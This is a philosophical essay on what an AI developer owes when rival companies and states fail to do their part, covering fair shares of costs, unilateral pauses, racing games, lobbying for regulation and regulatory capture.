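A variation on the example strengthens his objection. Suppose the five who give nothing have lost all their money. They have no duty to give, so it seems that only the other five share the project, and each owes 200. If the five who give nothing are instead rich and selfish, each of the others owes only 100. The hungry then receive 1,000 if the five are poor but 500 if they are selfish, which is hard to justify to the hungry.

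Murphy's complaint about unfairness is still sound, but the five who pay should direct it at the five who do not. They can give 200 each now, because hungry people cannot wait for the dispute to be settled, and demand 100 back from each defaulter later. The duty still has a limit. If nine people default and giving 1,000 would ruin the tenth, she need not give it, but her reason is the size of the sacrifice rather than the size of her share.

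The defaulters may also learn that others will pay for them. If the willing five give 200 each this year and two of them stop next year, the remaining three would have to give about 333 each. They might do more good over time by offering to match new contributions instead of covering the whole gap. If the money is for a well that costs 1,000 and the five can raise only 500, they should spend it on something else. Enoch notes that Valentini found counterexamples to each of the general rules that people should give more, the same or less when others default.

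These arguments apply differently to the developer's three rules. Under the payment rule, a developer owes creators money because it used their work. If all five developers had the same revenue, one could cover the others' shares by paying 10% instead of 2%, but it would not owe the extra, just as someone who pays for her own meal does not owe the restaurant for a stranger who leaves without paying. Murphy restricts his view to duties of beneficence, so a debt of this kind falls outside the dispute.

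The dispute does apply to dangers that the companies ought to deal with together. Suppose a team that tracks criminal use of all five companies' models would cost $50 million a year, or $10 million each, and the developer's four rivals refuse to contribute. Taking up all the slack would cost the developer 0.5% of its revenue. If the team would prevent serious crimes, it is hard to see why the developer should stop at $10 million just because that was its fair share.

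### When states do not do their part

The actor that fails to contribute may be a state. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies such as AI. Part of their argument concerns who must act when those with primary responsibility for human rights fail to meet it.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the modern three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the seat belt has saved 250,000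 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

On one common view of human rights, states have the primary duty to ensure people have food, health care and other essentials. If they cannot or will not, the duty may pass to others who can, such as richer countries. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that it can also pass to whoever controls a technology that would meet the need. On another view, everyone has these duties directly, but can choose how to fulfil them. Each should aim to do a fair share, and may have to do more when others plainly fail to help. Here Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite Karnein and Stemplowska.

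Suppose a government stops paying for doctors in a poor region, and the developer has a model that can recognise several common fatal diseases. On either view, the developer may have to offer the model there cheaply or for free. The human rights argument supports claims only until people's rights are secure. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend claims beyond that point by appealing to beneficence, fairness and the shared origins of knowledge. They also accept that inventors may deserve a larger return than others, though not the exclusive benefit.

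Their paper is about sharing benefits, so it does not show that a company must restrain itself when a state fails to regulate. Some of a regulator's work could still pass to the developer in the same way. The developer could give its rivals a method for making models safer, much as Volvo let other carmakers use its seat belt design, or publish the warnings that an agency would have published. It cannot take over the power to block a rival's release, because that power depends on authority as well as ability, and a private company that tried to use it would only be interfering with a competitor.

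### What happens if one company waits

Unlike giving to a fund, waiting alone may do no good or even do harm. In an invented example, the risk of a serious accident is 10% if all five developers proceed and 4% if all five wait. If one waits and the other four carry on as before, the risk is 9%, because one fewer company is training a larger model. But if the others speed up to replace it, and cut back on testing to do so, the risk is 11%.

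Let *p* be the probability that the rivals speed up. If the developer waits alone, the expected risk as a percentage is

9(1 − *p*) + 11*p* = 9 + 2*p*.

Waiting lowers the expected risk below 10% only if *p*, the chance of a speed-up, is less than one half. The expected risk from waiting is 9.5% if *p* is 25% and 10.5% if *p* is 75%. The break-even point depends on the other figures. If a speed-up raised the risk only to 10.2%, for example, waiting would help as long as *p* was below about 83%.

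The rivals might also follow the developer's example and wait. If all four did, the risk would fall to 4%. Let *q* be the probability that this happens. The expected risk, in percent, is then 9 + 2*p* − 5*q*. If there is a 10% chance that all four wait, waiting lowers the risk as long as the chance of a speed-up is below 75%. If the chance that all four wait is above one in seven, waiting lowers the risk even if they would speed up in every other case.

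The low risk of 4% under a joint wait therefore gives the developer a reason to wait alone only to the extent that its waiting makes a joint wait more likely. If it counted the 4% in any other way, it would make the same mistake as the pacifist in the ideal-world objection, who acts to suit a world she does not live in.

A company that wants to keep training will tend to overestimate *p* and underestimate *q*. It could ask people with no financial interest in the answer to estimate both, and look at how its rivals have reacted to its past delays. It could also announce the wait in advance and say on what terms it would continue, which might make rivals less likely to speed up and more likely to imitate it.

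### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game

Whether the rivals would join depends partly on what they want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would rather all wait than all race. In an assurance game, each side prefers to wait if the other waits, but to race if the other races. Everyone may be racing in either game, so the two can look identical from outside.

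*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a state would serve its own interests by pausing work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans in nearly all economically relevant domains. In the paper's model, each of two states either races or pauses, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Whether pausing serves a state's interests depends most on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be.

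A simplified version with two equally matched developers shows why. Finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second is worth nothing. If both wait, each has an even chance of finishing first and there is no catastrophe. If one or both race, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe, in which neither gets the prize and both suffer a loss. If only one races, it finishes first unless there is a catastrophe. The table gives the average result for one developer when the loss is 100 and when it is 400.

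| What the two developers do | Loss of 100 | Loss of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 50 | 50 |
| This one races, the other waits | 70 | 25 |
| Both race | 27.5 | −17.5 |
| This one waits, the other races | −15 | −60 |

With a loss of 100, the developer faces a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival waits, it gets 70 by racing and 50 by waiting. If its rival races, it gets 27.5 by racing and −15 by waiting. When the loss reaches about 233, the game changes to an assurance game. With a loss of 400, for example, the developer prefers to wait if its rival waits, because it gets 50 by waiting and only 25 by racing, but it still prefers to race if its rival races.

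In the assurance game, the developer should wait, even if it cares only about its own interests, when it is more than about 63% sure that the other developer will wait. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing serves its interests better no matter how sure it is. Better information about rivals could therefore end the race in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma someone would have to change the payoffs, for instance by fining companies that race.

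Roussel and colleagues use "Preemption" for the situation in which racing is the only stable outcome, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, and "Trust" for the assurance game. They also describe a case in which both states would pause whatever the other did, and another in which the leader pauses while the state behind it races to catch up. Pausing is easier to sustain when the winner has less of an advantage over the loser. Some uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither side can be confident of winning.

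The paper argues that fear of losing control of AI is growing, citing expert statements and opinion polls. In one poll, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is only indirect evidence of what governments or companies believe. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence.

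The model also covers two states, and assurance is harder to get among five companies. If each of the four rivals has an independent 80% chance of waiting, the chance that all four will wait is only about 41%.

Companies may also care less about a catastrophe than states do. A company can lose only what it owns, but the public could lose far more in an accident. A developer that gave full weight to the public's losses might see an assurance game where its rivals see a prisoner's dilemma. It would be right about the stakes, but it should still expect its rivals to race.

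### "Others will do it anyway"

Companies in a race often argue that if they hold back, someone worse will take their place. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) discusses this defence through a fictional company, OpenMind, which creates Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain who is very probably conscious. To make her safe and useful, OpenMind confines, deceives and repeatedly alters her. It might say that if it paused to treat her ethically, less scrupulous companies would capture the market and treat emulations far worse.

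Bradley and Saad call this reasoning "perversely self-fulfilling" because, if every company accepts it, together they create the competition that each gives as its excuse. Bradley and Saad add that OpenMind, as the leader, has a special burden not to contribute to a dangerous race. But they admit that the objection may not be decisive, because the ethics of technological races is difficult.

The best reply is that no company can decide for the others. If OpenMind's rivals will carry on whatever it does, then "they will do it anyway" is true, even if only because all the companies believe it of one another. Bank runs are similar. People who withdraw their savings help to cause the collapse they fear, but a depositor who refuses to join them may lose her money. It would be strange to call her fear unfounded on the grounds that nobody would need to withdraw if everyone stayed calm.

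This reply is convincing only if the company's own choice has little influence on the others. That is usually true of one depositor among thousands, but one of five AI companies has rivals that watch what it does and plan accordingly. The reply also doesn't excuse a company that starts the run by announcing the first much larger model while the others are still hesitating, because that company cannot claim it was only responding to a race. Pausing may also be safer for a company in the lead, so Bradley and Saad have good reason to ask more of it than of one struggling to keep up.

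Employees hear the same argument from their managers. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, describe engineers who find that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities, raise the problem, and meet with indifference or a threat to replace them. They propose a binding professional code like those in medicine, so that an engineer who refused could expect others in the profession to refuse too. If no company could find staff willing to do the work, no company would need to fear a rival that did it, and the managers' argument would no longer be true.

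### Acts that stay forbidden

So far the reason for waiting has been that it might reduce the risk to the public, but some duties do not depend on results. A bystander may not push a child into the pool just because a stranger is determined to do it anyway. Enoch's principle is consistent with this. According to the principle, the wrongness of the stranger's conduct makes no difference in itself, but this leaves open how far his conduct can affect what the bystander may do.

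Bradley and Saad are similarly suspicious of OpenMind's claim to be the lesser evil. People have often committed atrocities against outsiders for the supposed good of their own group, and we ordinarily set a very high bar for harming some people to benefit others. Suppose OpenMind would mistreat 900 emulations and a less careful rival would mistreat 1,000. The 900 could still complain that OpenMind had wronged them, and OpenMind could not answer that complaint by pointing out that its rival would have mistreated more. In a related discussion, Bradley and Saad note that a thief cannot repair the wrong to his victim by giving a stranger a generous present.

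They leave open whether such treatment could ever be justified. Someone who believes in absolute prohibitions would say it could not, even if the rival would mistreat a million emulations and OpenMind only ten. Others think a large enough difference would outweigh the wrong. A developer rarely has to settle this disagreement, because its cases are usually far from that extreme. If it knows that a model will injure some of its users, it must not hide the danger and release the model merely because a rival would release something similar next month.

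Training a larger model is a harder case, because it puts the public at risk but is not certain to harm anyone. We accept some such risks, such as ordinary driving. But with the invented figures above, the developer adds one percentage point to the chance of a serious accident by continuing, if its rivals would carry on as before once it stopped. Bradley and Saad say that a 1% chance of serious harm is far more than we would let an airline or a drinks manufacturer impose on people. On a strict view, the developer must therefore stop, even if its rivals would then speed up and raise the total risk to 11%.

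The strict view is hard to accept here, because the waiting rule exists to protect the public, and the public would presumably rather face a risk of 10% than one of 11%. A developer that stopped would follow the rule itself but leave the public at greater risk. However, the public would want good evidence that rivals would speed up if the developer stopped, and would have little reason to take the developer's word for it.

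## The duty to help create the missing regime

A developer that cannot block its rivals' releases, and would achieve little by waiting alone, can still try to persuade legislators to enact the three rules. On this view, a developer should mainly work to bring about an ideal regime rather than follow its rules before they are enacted. The duty to help create a just institution is a transitional duty.

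Rawls treats this duty as part of the natural duty of justice, and he states its limit in two ways in *A Theory of Justice*. One passage says people must help if they can do so "without too much cost to ourselves", and another says "with little cost to ourselves". A rich company could owe a great deal under the first wording and much less under the second.

### How much is too much

Suppose the developer makes a profit of $2 billion a year. To promote the testing rule, it would spend $20 million a year advising legislators and publishing its test methods. That is 1% of its profit, which hardly seems too much. But once the rule took effect, delayed launches would cost it another $400 million a year. If that loss also counts, the total is 21% of its profit.

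There is a good reason not to count what a developer would lose under just rules when deciding how much it must do to help create them. If such losses counted, those who gain most from an injustice would have the weakest duty to end it. A slave owner would have had a better excuse for opposing abolition than a neighbour who owned no slaves. The developer can count what it gives up by helping, such as money, staff time, and customers who leave when it admits its models' faults. Losses under the new rules might still count if the rules bound the developer but not its foreign competitors, because some of the loss would then come from an unfair disadvantage.

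Managers' objection that the money belongs to shareholders is weak if the company already spends shareholders' money on politics. A company that pays lobbyists $30 million a year to seek tax credits can hardly claim that it can't afford $20 million for a testing law.

Neither of Rawls's wordings makes the limit depend on what is at stake, but it presumably should. We expect people to give up more to save a life than to return a lost wallet. A developer whose models create the danger also has less reason to complain about the burden than an ordinary citizen who takes up the same cause.

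### Three conditions on a policy

Rawls held that a policy for dealing with injustice must be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. All three conditions limit what the developer may do to create the regime.

Suppose the developer's engineers could make a model shut down a hospital's computers, and the shock would lead legislators to pass the testing rule within a month. The stunt would be politically possible and effective, but it would endanger patients, so it is not permissible. The developer also may not exaggerate its test results to frighten legislators. *Three roles of ideal theory* treats this kind of limit on means as the most plausible use of Rawls's ideal theory, more plausible than using it as a long-term target or as a way to tell which injustice most urgently needs a remedy.

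The developer can easily misjudge what is politically possible. If its four rivals will fight a payment law, it may take their opposition into account, but it must not count its own opposition as an obstacle, just as it must not treat its own part in the race as something outside its control.

Judging effectiveness requires evidence that philosophers do not usually have. Hendrix (2010), in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?*, quotes Simmons's view that political scientists, economists and psychologists are better placed to judge it, and that they need detailed knowledge of the society. An AI company employs few such people, and although it may know more than anyone about its models, it may know little about how laws are made.

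### Simmons on the route to full justice

In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), Simmons argued that most criticism of Rawls's distinction was superficial or misguided. He thought we should ask whether a reform is possible and effective as part of a strategy for ending all of a society's injustices, rather than apply the three conditions to each reform by itself. Hendrix explains that this can mean choosing a policy that is morally worse in the short term because it leaves open a path that the better policy would permanently close.

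Suppose the earlier bargain, in which legislators enact the payment and waiting rules but ban compulsory testing for ten years, would do 4 units of good a year, and all three rules together would do 10. Over ten years, the bargain would do 40 units of good. If the developer and its allies refuse it and win all three rules after three years, the rules would do 70 units in the remaining seven. If they fail, there is no benefit. Refusing is therefore better if their chance of success is above about 57%.

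If the campaign takes five years, refusing is better only if the chance of success is above 80%. If it takes more than six, refusing is worse even if success is certain. So Simmons is right that a quick gain can be a mistake, but whether this one is depends on how long the campaign would take and how likely it is to succeed, which few people could forecast with confidence.

Sen thought that comparing the available options is enough, just as we can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing about Everest. Simmons replied that if we want to reach the highest mountain in the range, the higher of two peaks may lead to a dead end while the lower one is on the way.

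Sen's approach can accommodate much of this reply. The developer can compare accepting the bargain with refusing it, but must consider what will probably follow from each option, not only next year's results. The ten-year ban then counts against the bargain like any other bad effect. The developer needs to know that a testing law would be a large improvement, but not whether the three rules are the best possible.

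### Better at getting better

In *Social Reform in a Complex World* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2020), Jacob Barrett tries to settle how far ahead reformers should look. He agrees with Simmons that solving problems one at a time can hinder greater justice later. One reform may create an interest group strong enough to prevent the next, which he calls lock-in. Another may provoke a backlash, as the prohibition of alcohol did. For example, if thousands of people lost their jobs because of a badly run six-month pause, voters might reject every later attempt to slow the industry.

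But Barrett thinks reformers should not give up a fairly certain gain to aim for the ideal. They would have to know which institutions they could eventually reach, which of those would be the most just, and which steps lead there, and he thinks we cannot know any of these well enough. Errors also accumulate as we look further ahead. If the developer is 80% sure of each of five predictions, assuming the earlier ones are right, it should be only about 33% sure that all five are right.

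This goes further than Gaus's preference for local improvements, because Barrett still wants reformers to plan for the long term. He recommends making institutions "better at getting better", so that they can try many solutions, keep those that succeed and learn from those that fail. In the developer's industry, a law that makes all five companies report incidents in the same format may have value beyond its immediate effects, because legislators can use the reports to see which further rules they need. A testing law that expires after four years unless legislators renew it would give them a chance to correct it.

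Flexibility also has drawbacks. If a law has an expiry date, the industry's lobbyists know when to attack it, and legislators who can easily improve a law can also easily weaken it. The developer should therefore ask who is likely to have the most influence when the law comes up for renewal.

Wiens has similar doubts about treating an ideal as a destination. In *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier* (2014), he models the limit on political change on the economists' production possibility frontier, which is the limit on what combinations of goods an economy can produce with its resources. He concludes that nobody can work out whether a particular long-range goal lies within the political limit. In *Against Ideal Guidance, Again* (2023), he accepts most of his critics' objections to a related argument of his. He still holds that ideal theories are uninformative for some practical purposes,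 but leaves open that they may be informative for others.

Hendrix suggests a compromise. He thinks that anyone who wants to improve society must have at least an implicit idea of a better one. The ideal therefore comes first logically, though not necessarily in time, so we may do best to start with the injustices we already know how to reduce. This seems about right for the developer. It needs an idea of the ideal regime to notice that the bargain gives away something important, but it can oppose the ten-year ban without knowing every step toward that regime.

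### Making the impossible possible

What is politically possible can change. Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith treat feasibility as roughly the probability that people would succeed if they tried. According to the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy article, on such models we make a goal more feasible by raising the probability that we will achieve it.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that legislators will try to set up a testing body. If they do, there is a 20% chance that it will work, because hardly anyone knows how to test large models. The overall chance of a working body is 1%, and the developer may conclude that the idea is hopeless. But the 5% is low partly because all five companies lobby against the law. If they stopped, it might rise to 50%. If the developer also trained testers and published its methods, the chance that the body would work might rise to 60%. The overall chance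 would then be 30%, without any scientific discovery or constitutional change.

When someone calls a law infeasible, the chance that legislators would succeed if they tried is also more relevant than the chance that they will try, which may be low only because they lack the will. Someone who refuses to support a law and then calls it impossible because it has no support is much like Professor Procrastinate, who uses his own habits as an excuse.

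A duty to widen the options follows fairly naturally. It would be pointless to order a town council with no fire engine to put out a fire tonight, but if the council could have bought an engine and never did, its inability is no excuse. Similarly, although the developer cannot submit its models to a public testing body this year, it can help create the conditions for one to exist.

New powers can also make bad outcomes more feasible. If engineers build a system that lets an agency check whether a company has stopped training, a hostile government could use it to spy on research. Developers therefore have a duty to widen the options with some care about who will be able to use them.

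### What the duty can ask of a developer

What the developer should do depends on why the regime is missing. Hendrix describes three views of what obstructs justice. In John Stuart Mill's tradition, the main obstacle is custom, meaning inherited beliefs that people never examine. In Karl Marx's tradition, it is economic organisation, which also shapes what people believe. In Michel Foucault's tradition, institutions and accepted knowledge sustain each other, so reformers have reason to distrust even their own moral judgments.

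If legislators know too little about advanced models to write good rules for them, the natural remedy is for developers to disclose more. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists tasks for which only the developer of an advanced model could take primary responsibility. They include publishing information about the model's risks, giving the model to the government for national security tests before release, and reporting how people use it so that economists can study its effects on jobs.

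If the obstacle is economic, more information may change little, because legislators may already understand the dangers but fear losing the industry's jobs and donations. The developer can then do more by telling them publicly that it supports the testing rule and would not move abroad if they passed it. Support for "sensible regulation" helps much less, because any company can offer it and then object to every actual bill.

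Not lobbying against the regime is the least costly part of the duty, since it saves money. The duty also has to cover the trade associations the developer belongs to. If the developer praises the testing rule while paying $3 million a year to an association that campaigns against it, it is funding the opposition. It may still oppose a badly drafted bill, but it should say which changes would win its support, and support the bill if they are made.

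Some of the work is practical. A testing body would need trained staff, reliable methods and secure computers. An agency running a payment scheme would need records of whose work went into each model, and only the developer can keep these from the start. If the developer deletes them, a future payment law may be unworkable. The waiting rule needs some way to check that a company has stopped training, since its rivals will not accept its word.

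Ball notes that sharing safety research could save companies effort, but that those which share it directly risk breaking competition law. He thinks they need a government agency or private governance body as an intermediary. If he is right, the duty also includes helping to set one up.

### Conditional promises

A company that would wait only if its rivals waited can promise to wait on that condition. Such a promise is most useful in an assurance game, where the main obstacle is the fear of waiting alone. Suppose each of the five developers signs a pledge that takes effect only when all five have signed. None of them risks waiting alone by signing, and each developer that signs reassures the others.

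The pledge is less useful in a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer would rather break it while the others keep it. In the earlier two-developer example with a catastrophe loss of 100, a developer would gain 20 by breaking the pledge. The pledge would hold if each developer paid a deposit worth more than 20 and forfeited it for racing first. The developers would need someone outside the industry to hold the money and decide who had broken the pledge.

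A private pledge to restrict production might also be an illegal cartel. The developer could avoid this problem by making its promise to the legislature instead. It could promise to start the wait on the day a law or an officially approved agreement binds all five, and to give the inspectors full access. This would not bind its rivals, but they could no longer argue that no company in the industry would accept such a rule.

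A developer that offers to wait only if every AI company in the world does so, with perfect verification, has promised almost nothing. If it offers to wait once its four main rivals do, they might accept. Where a partial wait would do some good, it could promise to join if any three of the four agree.

### Advocacy as a cheap substitute

Critics may suspect that companies like this duty because it is cheap. The developer could spend $5 million campaigning for a payment law, keep the $200 million it would owe if the law passed, and enjoy a reputation for responsibility. It might even support the law only because it expects the law to fail.

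A campaign's low cost is not in itself a fault. If all five companies had the same revenue, the payment law would bring creators $1 billion a year. A $5 million campaign that raised the law's chance of passing by one percentage point would then be worth $10 million a year to them on average. Per dollar, the campaign could do creators more good than paying them directly.

But if the developer wronged creators by using their work without asking, its campaign does not repair that wrong, however much good the campaign does. A debtor who spends his creditor's money campaigning for prompt payment still owes the debt. The objection is therefore strong where the developer already owes something to particular people. It is also strong where the developer could easily prevent harm by its own conduct, and a company that campaigns for compulsory testing while releasing untested models has no good answer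 to it.

The objection is weaker against the waiting rule. If pausing alone would do no good, a developer that campaigns for a joint pause instead is not avoiding a useful sacrifice. Critics should look at whether the developer is willing to give anything up, such as whether it still supports the bill when the bill is likely to pass, and whether it would accept a start date early enough to interrupt its own next training run. A developer that asks for a pause only after finishing its largest model has chosen the time when waiting sets it back least and perhaps sets its rivals back most.

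### Who writes the rules

The more useful the developer's help is, the more influence the developer has over the result. Regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules or the regulator meant to control it to its own advantage, does not require bad intentions. Suppose the developer drafts a rule that requires $50 million of tests for each new model. Testing one model would cost the developer 0.5% of its revenue, but it would cost a new company with $100 million in revenue 50%. The developer may sincerely believe that every test is necessary, and it would still gain if the rule drove the new company out of business.

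Foucault's warning is most useful here. The running example assumes that the developer knows the best rules, but legislators cannot assume this about a real company. Its staff learned inside the industry what counts as a serious risk, a reasonable test or a practical deadline. They may leave out a good rule without deciding to, because nobody they work with would suggest it.

Legislators can take evidence from companies without letting them make the decisions. Excluding companies altogether would lose knowledge about their models that nobody else has. The developer can publish everything it sends legislators, so that creators, rivals and independent researchers can reply. It can pay for training testers without choosing who gets the jobs. If a rule would shut out smaller competitors, the developer can describe that effect and leave the decision to others.

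Ball instead proposes that the government authorise and oversee several private bodies, each of which would check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball expects the bodies to compete and try different methods, and he includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

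The safeguards would have to be strong, because developers would be choosing their own inspectors. In the earlier voice-cloning example, if the developer had to pay for its customers' fraud, running the standard checks would be its most profitable choice. If a lenient inspector let it skip the checks and still gave it legal protection, it would earn most by running none. Competition among inspectors could therefore remove the developer's incentive to be careful, unless the government quickly closed down the lenient ones.

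There is also a democratic objection, which applies even if the developer is right about the rules. A company that spends $50 million on advertising for a good law has far more than the equal say Christiano defends. The duty to support just institutions is therefore a better reason to provide evidence and make public commitments than to spend on campaigns. If the developer's rivals spend heavily on the other side, that may justify answering their claims, but it does not give the developer a right to outspend the public.

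### Should anyone describe ideal AI governance?

In 2018 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a field of research on ideal governance for AI, which would study the institutions we should eventually want as well as the dangers we should avoid. Some people think such work is dangerous. Karl Popper warned that people with a blueprint for a perfect society may use violence to achieve it. Robert Nozick doubted that any single way of life could suit everyone, so a detailed utopia would probably oppress somebody.

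These warnings apply more to some ideals than to others. The developer's three rules don't prescribe how people should live, and most people could accept them whatever their idea of a good life. The danger is greater when an AI company claims to be building a wonderful future for humanity, because almost any present harm can look small beside it. Defenders of the field rightly reply that people can revise an ideal as they learn more, but a company that has invested billions of dollars in one vision of the future will find this harder than a philosopher does.

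Another objection is that AI changes too fast for a description of ideal rules to be useful. The waiting rule, for example, is based on the assumption that larger models are more dangerous. But Ball points out that reasoning models became much more capable through further training of existing models, and that many legal thresholds written earlier would not have covered them. A developer could follow the waiting rule and still release a far more capable model every month.

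Ball prefers rules about how to solve problems and settle disputes over rules that aim at a specific result, and he compares the task to writing a constitution. He thinks society may need an entirely different regime once advanced AI is established, and that nobody can predict what that regime should be. He would regulate the companies that build the most advanced systems, including their internal practices, to avoid tying the law to one kind of model.

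Even so, a procedure needs a purpose, or nobody could tell whether it was working. If the waiting rule exists to give the public time to prepare for dangerous new abilities, the developer can see that a rule based on size no longer does this. It should then tell legislators, even though the outdated rule would let it carry on.

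## Distance, urgency and partial realisation as tests

A campaign for the three rules may take years, and meanwhile the developer must decide which of them to follow on its own. One proposal is that the decision depends on how far present arrangements are from the ideal regime, how urgent a need each rule would meet, and how satisfactory it would be to put part of the rule into effect immediately.

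A search of the literature found no text that states these criteria together. They come from separate discussions, so the set should not be attributed to any one author. Rawls comes closest. He ranked injustices by how far they deviate from perfect justice and wanted people to begin with the worst. He also held that reform must lead towards conditions in which the remaining restrictions on liberty are no longer justified, and that an unequal liberty must be acceptable to the people who have less of it. But he was explaining how to judge a society's institutions, not what one company owes.

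### Distance weakens both guides

Gaus's doubts about distant goals are a reason to rely less on a remote ideal than on a nearby one. Seth Lazar, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, argues that people trying to foresee the ethical problems of AI should stay within a technological horizon. This horizon covers the possible worlds we can understand reasonably well, given what we know now about AI and the society that will use it. A rule that makes five known companies wait six months is probably within it, while rules for an economy that AI systems run without human managers are probably outside it. A developer that tried to follow such distant rules today would mostly be guessing what they are.

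A remote ideal can also hide what is wrong now. In a perfectly just society no university would need to consider an applicant's race, and some people conclude that no university should consider it today. Fazelpour and Lipton give this argument against affirmative action as an example of ideal theorising, which they think can obscure the causes of present injustice.

But a wide gap between the law and the ideal also weakens the claim of existing law. Rawls held that existing institutions are unjust to the extent that they depart from the ideal without sufficient reason. Copyright may be an example. When a court finds it fair to use copyright works without payment, the owners can neither object nor get paid, as Victoria University of Wellington's *AI companies want copyright exemptions* (2025) points out. If the ideal regime would pay them, existing law gives them none of what they should have.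 This does not entitle a company to break the law, but it makes "we did what the law requires" a weaker defence.

An ideal can be easy to picture even when the law falls far short of it. The rule that developers pay creators is an example. The law requires no payment, but companies pay people every day, so the developer can predict fairly well what will happen if it sends creators money. In this case, the law's distance from the ideal is a reason to do more than the law requires. When the law is poor and the ideal is also hard to picture, neither gives much guidance, and the developer has to rely on ordinary duties such as not injuring or deceiving people. A company that calls the ideal "a long way off" should therefore explain whether it means that the law is bad or that nobody can tell what the ideal would require.

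### Which needs are urgent

Urgency here means the moral weight of an unmet need, not how soon something must happen. In *Preference and urgency*, T. M. Scanlon (1975) asked what standard we should use to compare an action's effects on different people. An objective standard, unlike a subjective one, does not rely only on those people's preferences.

Scanlon, in a passage that the writer Matt Bruenig quotes and criticises, imagines someone who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon thinks this person's claim on strangers for help with the monument is weaker than a claim for help in getting enough to eat, even if both would require the same sacrifice from the strangers.

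Scanlon thought we appear to use objective standards, because subjective ones give results that clash badly with our intuitions. But he admitted that the reasons for using objective standards seem inconclusive and possibly circular. For instance, someone might say that hunger is urgent because people can claim help with it, and that they can claim help because it is urgent.

Two decades later, Scanlon (1996) argued in *The Status of Well-Being* that the measures we use in moral argument already reflect ideas about what people owe one another. Rawls, for example, compares people's shares of goods such as income, wealth and liberties. Two people can have equal shares even if one is much happier, because the measure covers only what a society's basic institutions are responsible for providing.

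This does not remove the circularity, but it gives the developer a better question: which of a creator's interests must a company answer for if it used her work? Those interests probably include her income from that work, but not her sadness that machines can now draw, even if she feels it deeply.

Some of the complaints creators make are about consent rather than need. Pasquale and Sun (2024) objected that large technology companies had trained models on authors' works without consent, often through opaque processes, and thought the leading companies were unlikely to offer compensation. A wealthy novelist can complain about the lack of consent as justifiably as a poor one, but her complaint counts for little if complaints are weighed by urgency of need.

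Rawls ranked injustices by the order of his principles. Violations of basic liberties come first, then violations of fair equality of opportunity, and then economic inequalities that do not benefit the worst off. He called this order lexical because it works like a dictionary, where a word's second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Lars Moen notes in *Three roles of ideal theory* that Rawls considered the order only an approximate solution and allowed that intolerable consequences might justify departing from it.

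Zanitelli, in *Priority of Liberty under Non-Ideal Circumstances*, concludes that a strong version of this priority has unbearable consequences, which are worse in non-ideal conditions than under strict compliance. A poor state might have to spend its whole budget preventing minor violations of free speech and leave nothing for schools. A developer can still borrow the general idea and put serious threats to life before losses of income, without assuming that the smallest risk to life outweighs any loss of income.

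An urgent need can justify a quick remedy that is far from perfect. Suppose wrong advice from the five companies' models seriously injures ten people a month. A public testing body that will open in 18 months would prevent all these injuries. The developer could release a free filter today that would prevent six of the ten. The filter would reduce the number of people injured before the body opens from 180 to 72.

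The filter might also delay the testing body by making legislators less worried. Each month of delay would lead to four more injuries, so the filter does more good than harm unless it delays the body by more than 27 months. This threshold would be the same if the models injured twenty people a month and the filter prevented twelve of those injuries, because the injuries prevented by the filter and those caused by the delay would both double.

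Urgency matters for other reasons. It helps justify the remedy's other drawbacks, such as the money the developer spends or the harmless answers the filter blocks. Serious needs also often cannot be met later. Nobody can undo a permanent injury when the testing body opens, but the developer can pay an author $500 in two years, with interest. The case for a poor remedy now is therefore strongest when a need is serious and cannot wait.

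### What a partial remedy has to achieve

Immediate realisation means putting part of the ideal into effect now, with the actors and powers available. It is satisfactory if it secures enough of the value the rule protects, the people affected could accept it, and it leaves fuller reform possible.

Whether paying for training data secures the value at stake depends on what the payment is for. Tech Policy Press' *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers* argues that licensing requirements would not stop automation. Creators and publishers tend to believe that companies can also build good models from licensed work. If they are right, a company that pays for its training data can still sell a model that replaces illustrators, so the payment rule does little to protect creators' jobs, whether one company follows it or all five do. If the rule's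 purpose is to pay people for the use of their work, one company can achieve much of that alone.

The risk with testing is that it becomes a formality. The research review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) discusses "symbolic compliance", in which companies adopt documents or review procedures that satisfy regulators but do not materially change what the companies do. It recommends that regulators rely less on exhaustive reports and build accountability into the authority to make decisions. The developer can apply this to itself by requiring the executive who approves launches to answer the testers' findings in writing before each one. The tests are then more likely to matter than if the findings go to a department that has no say over launches, where they may change nothing.

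Showing that people could accept a partial remedy is harder than showing that they eventually do. Rawls imagines a psychological process that could convert two people of different religions to each other's faith. Both would sincerely accept their new beliefs, but he thinks we still may not impose the process on them. Similarly, a developer cannot show that its payment scheme was acceptable by pointing out that creators have stopped complaining, because they may have got used to it or given up.

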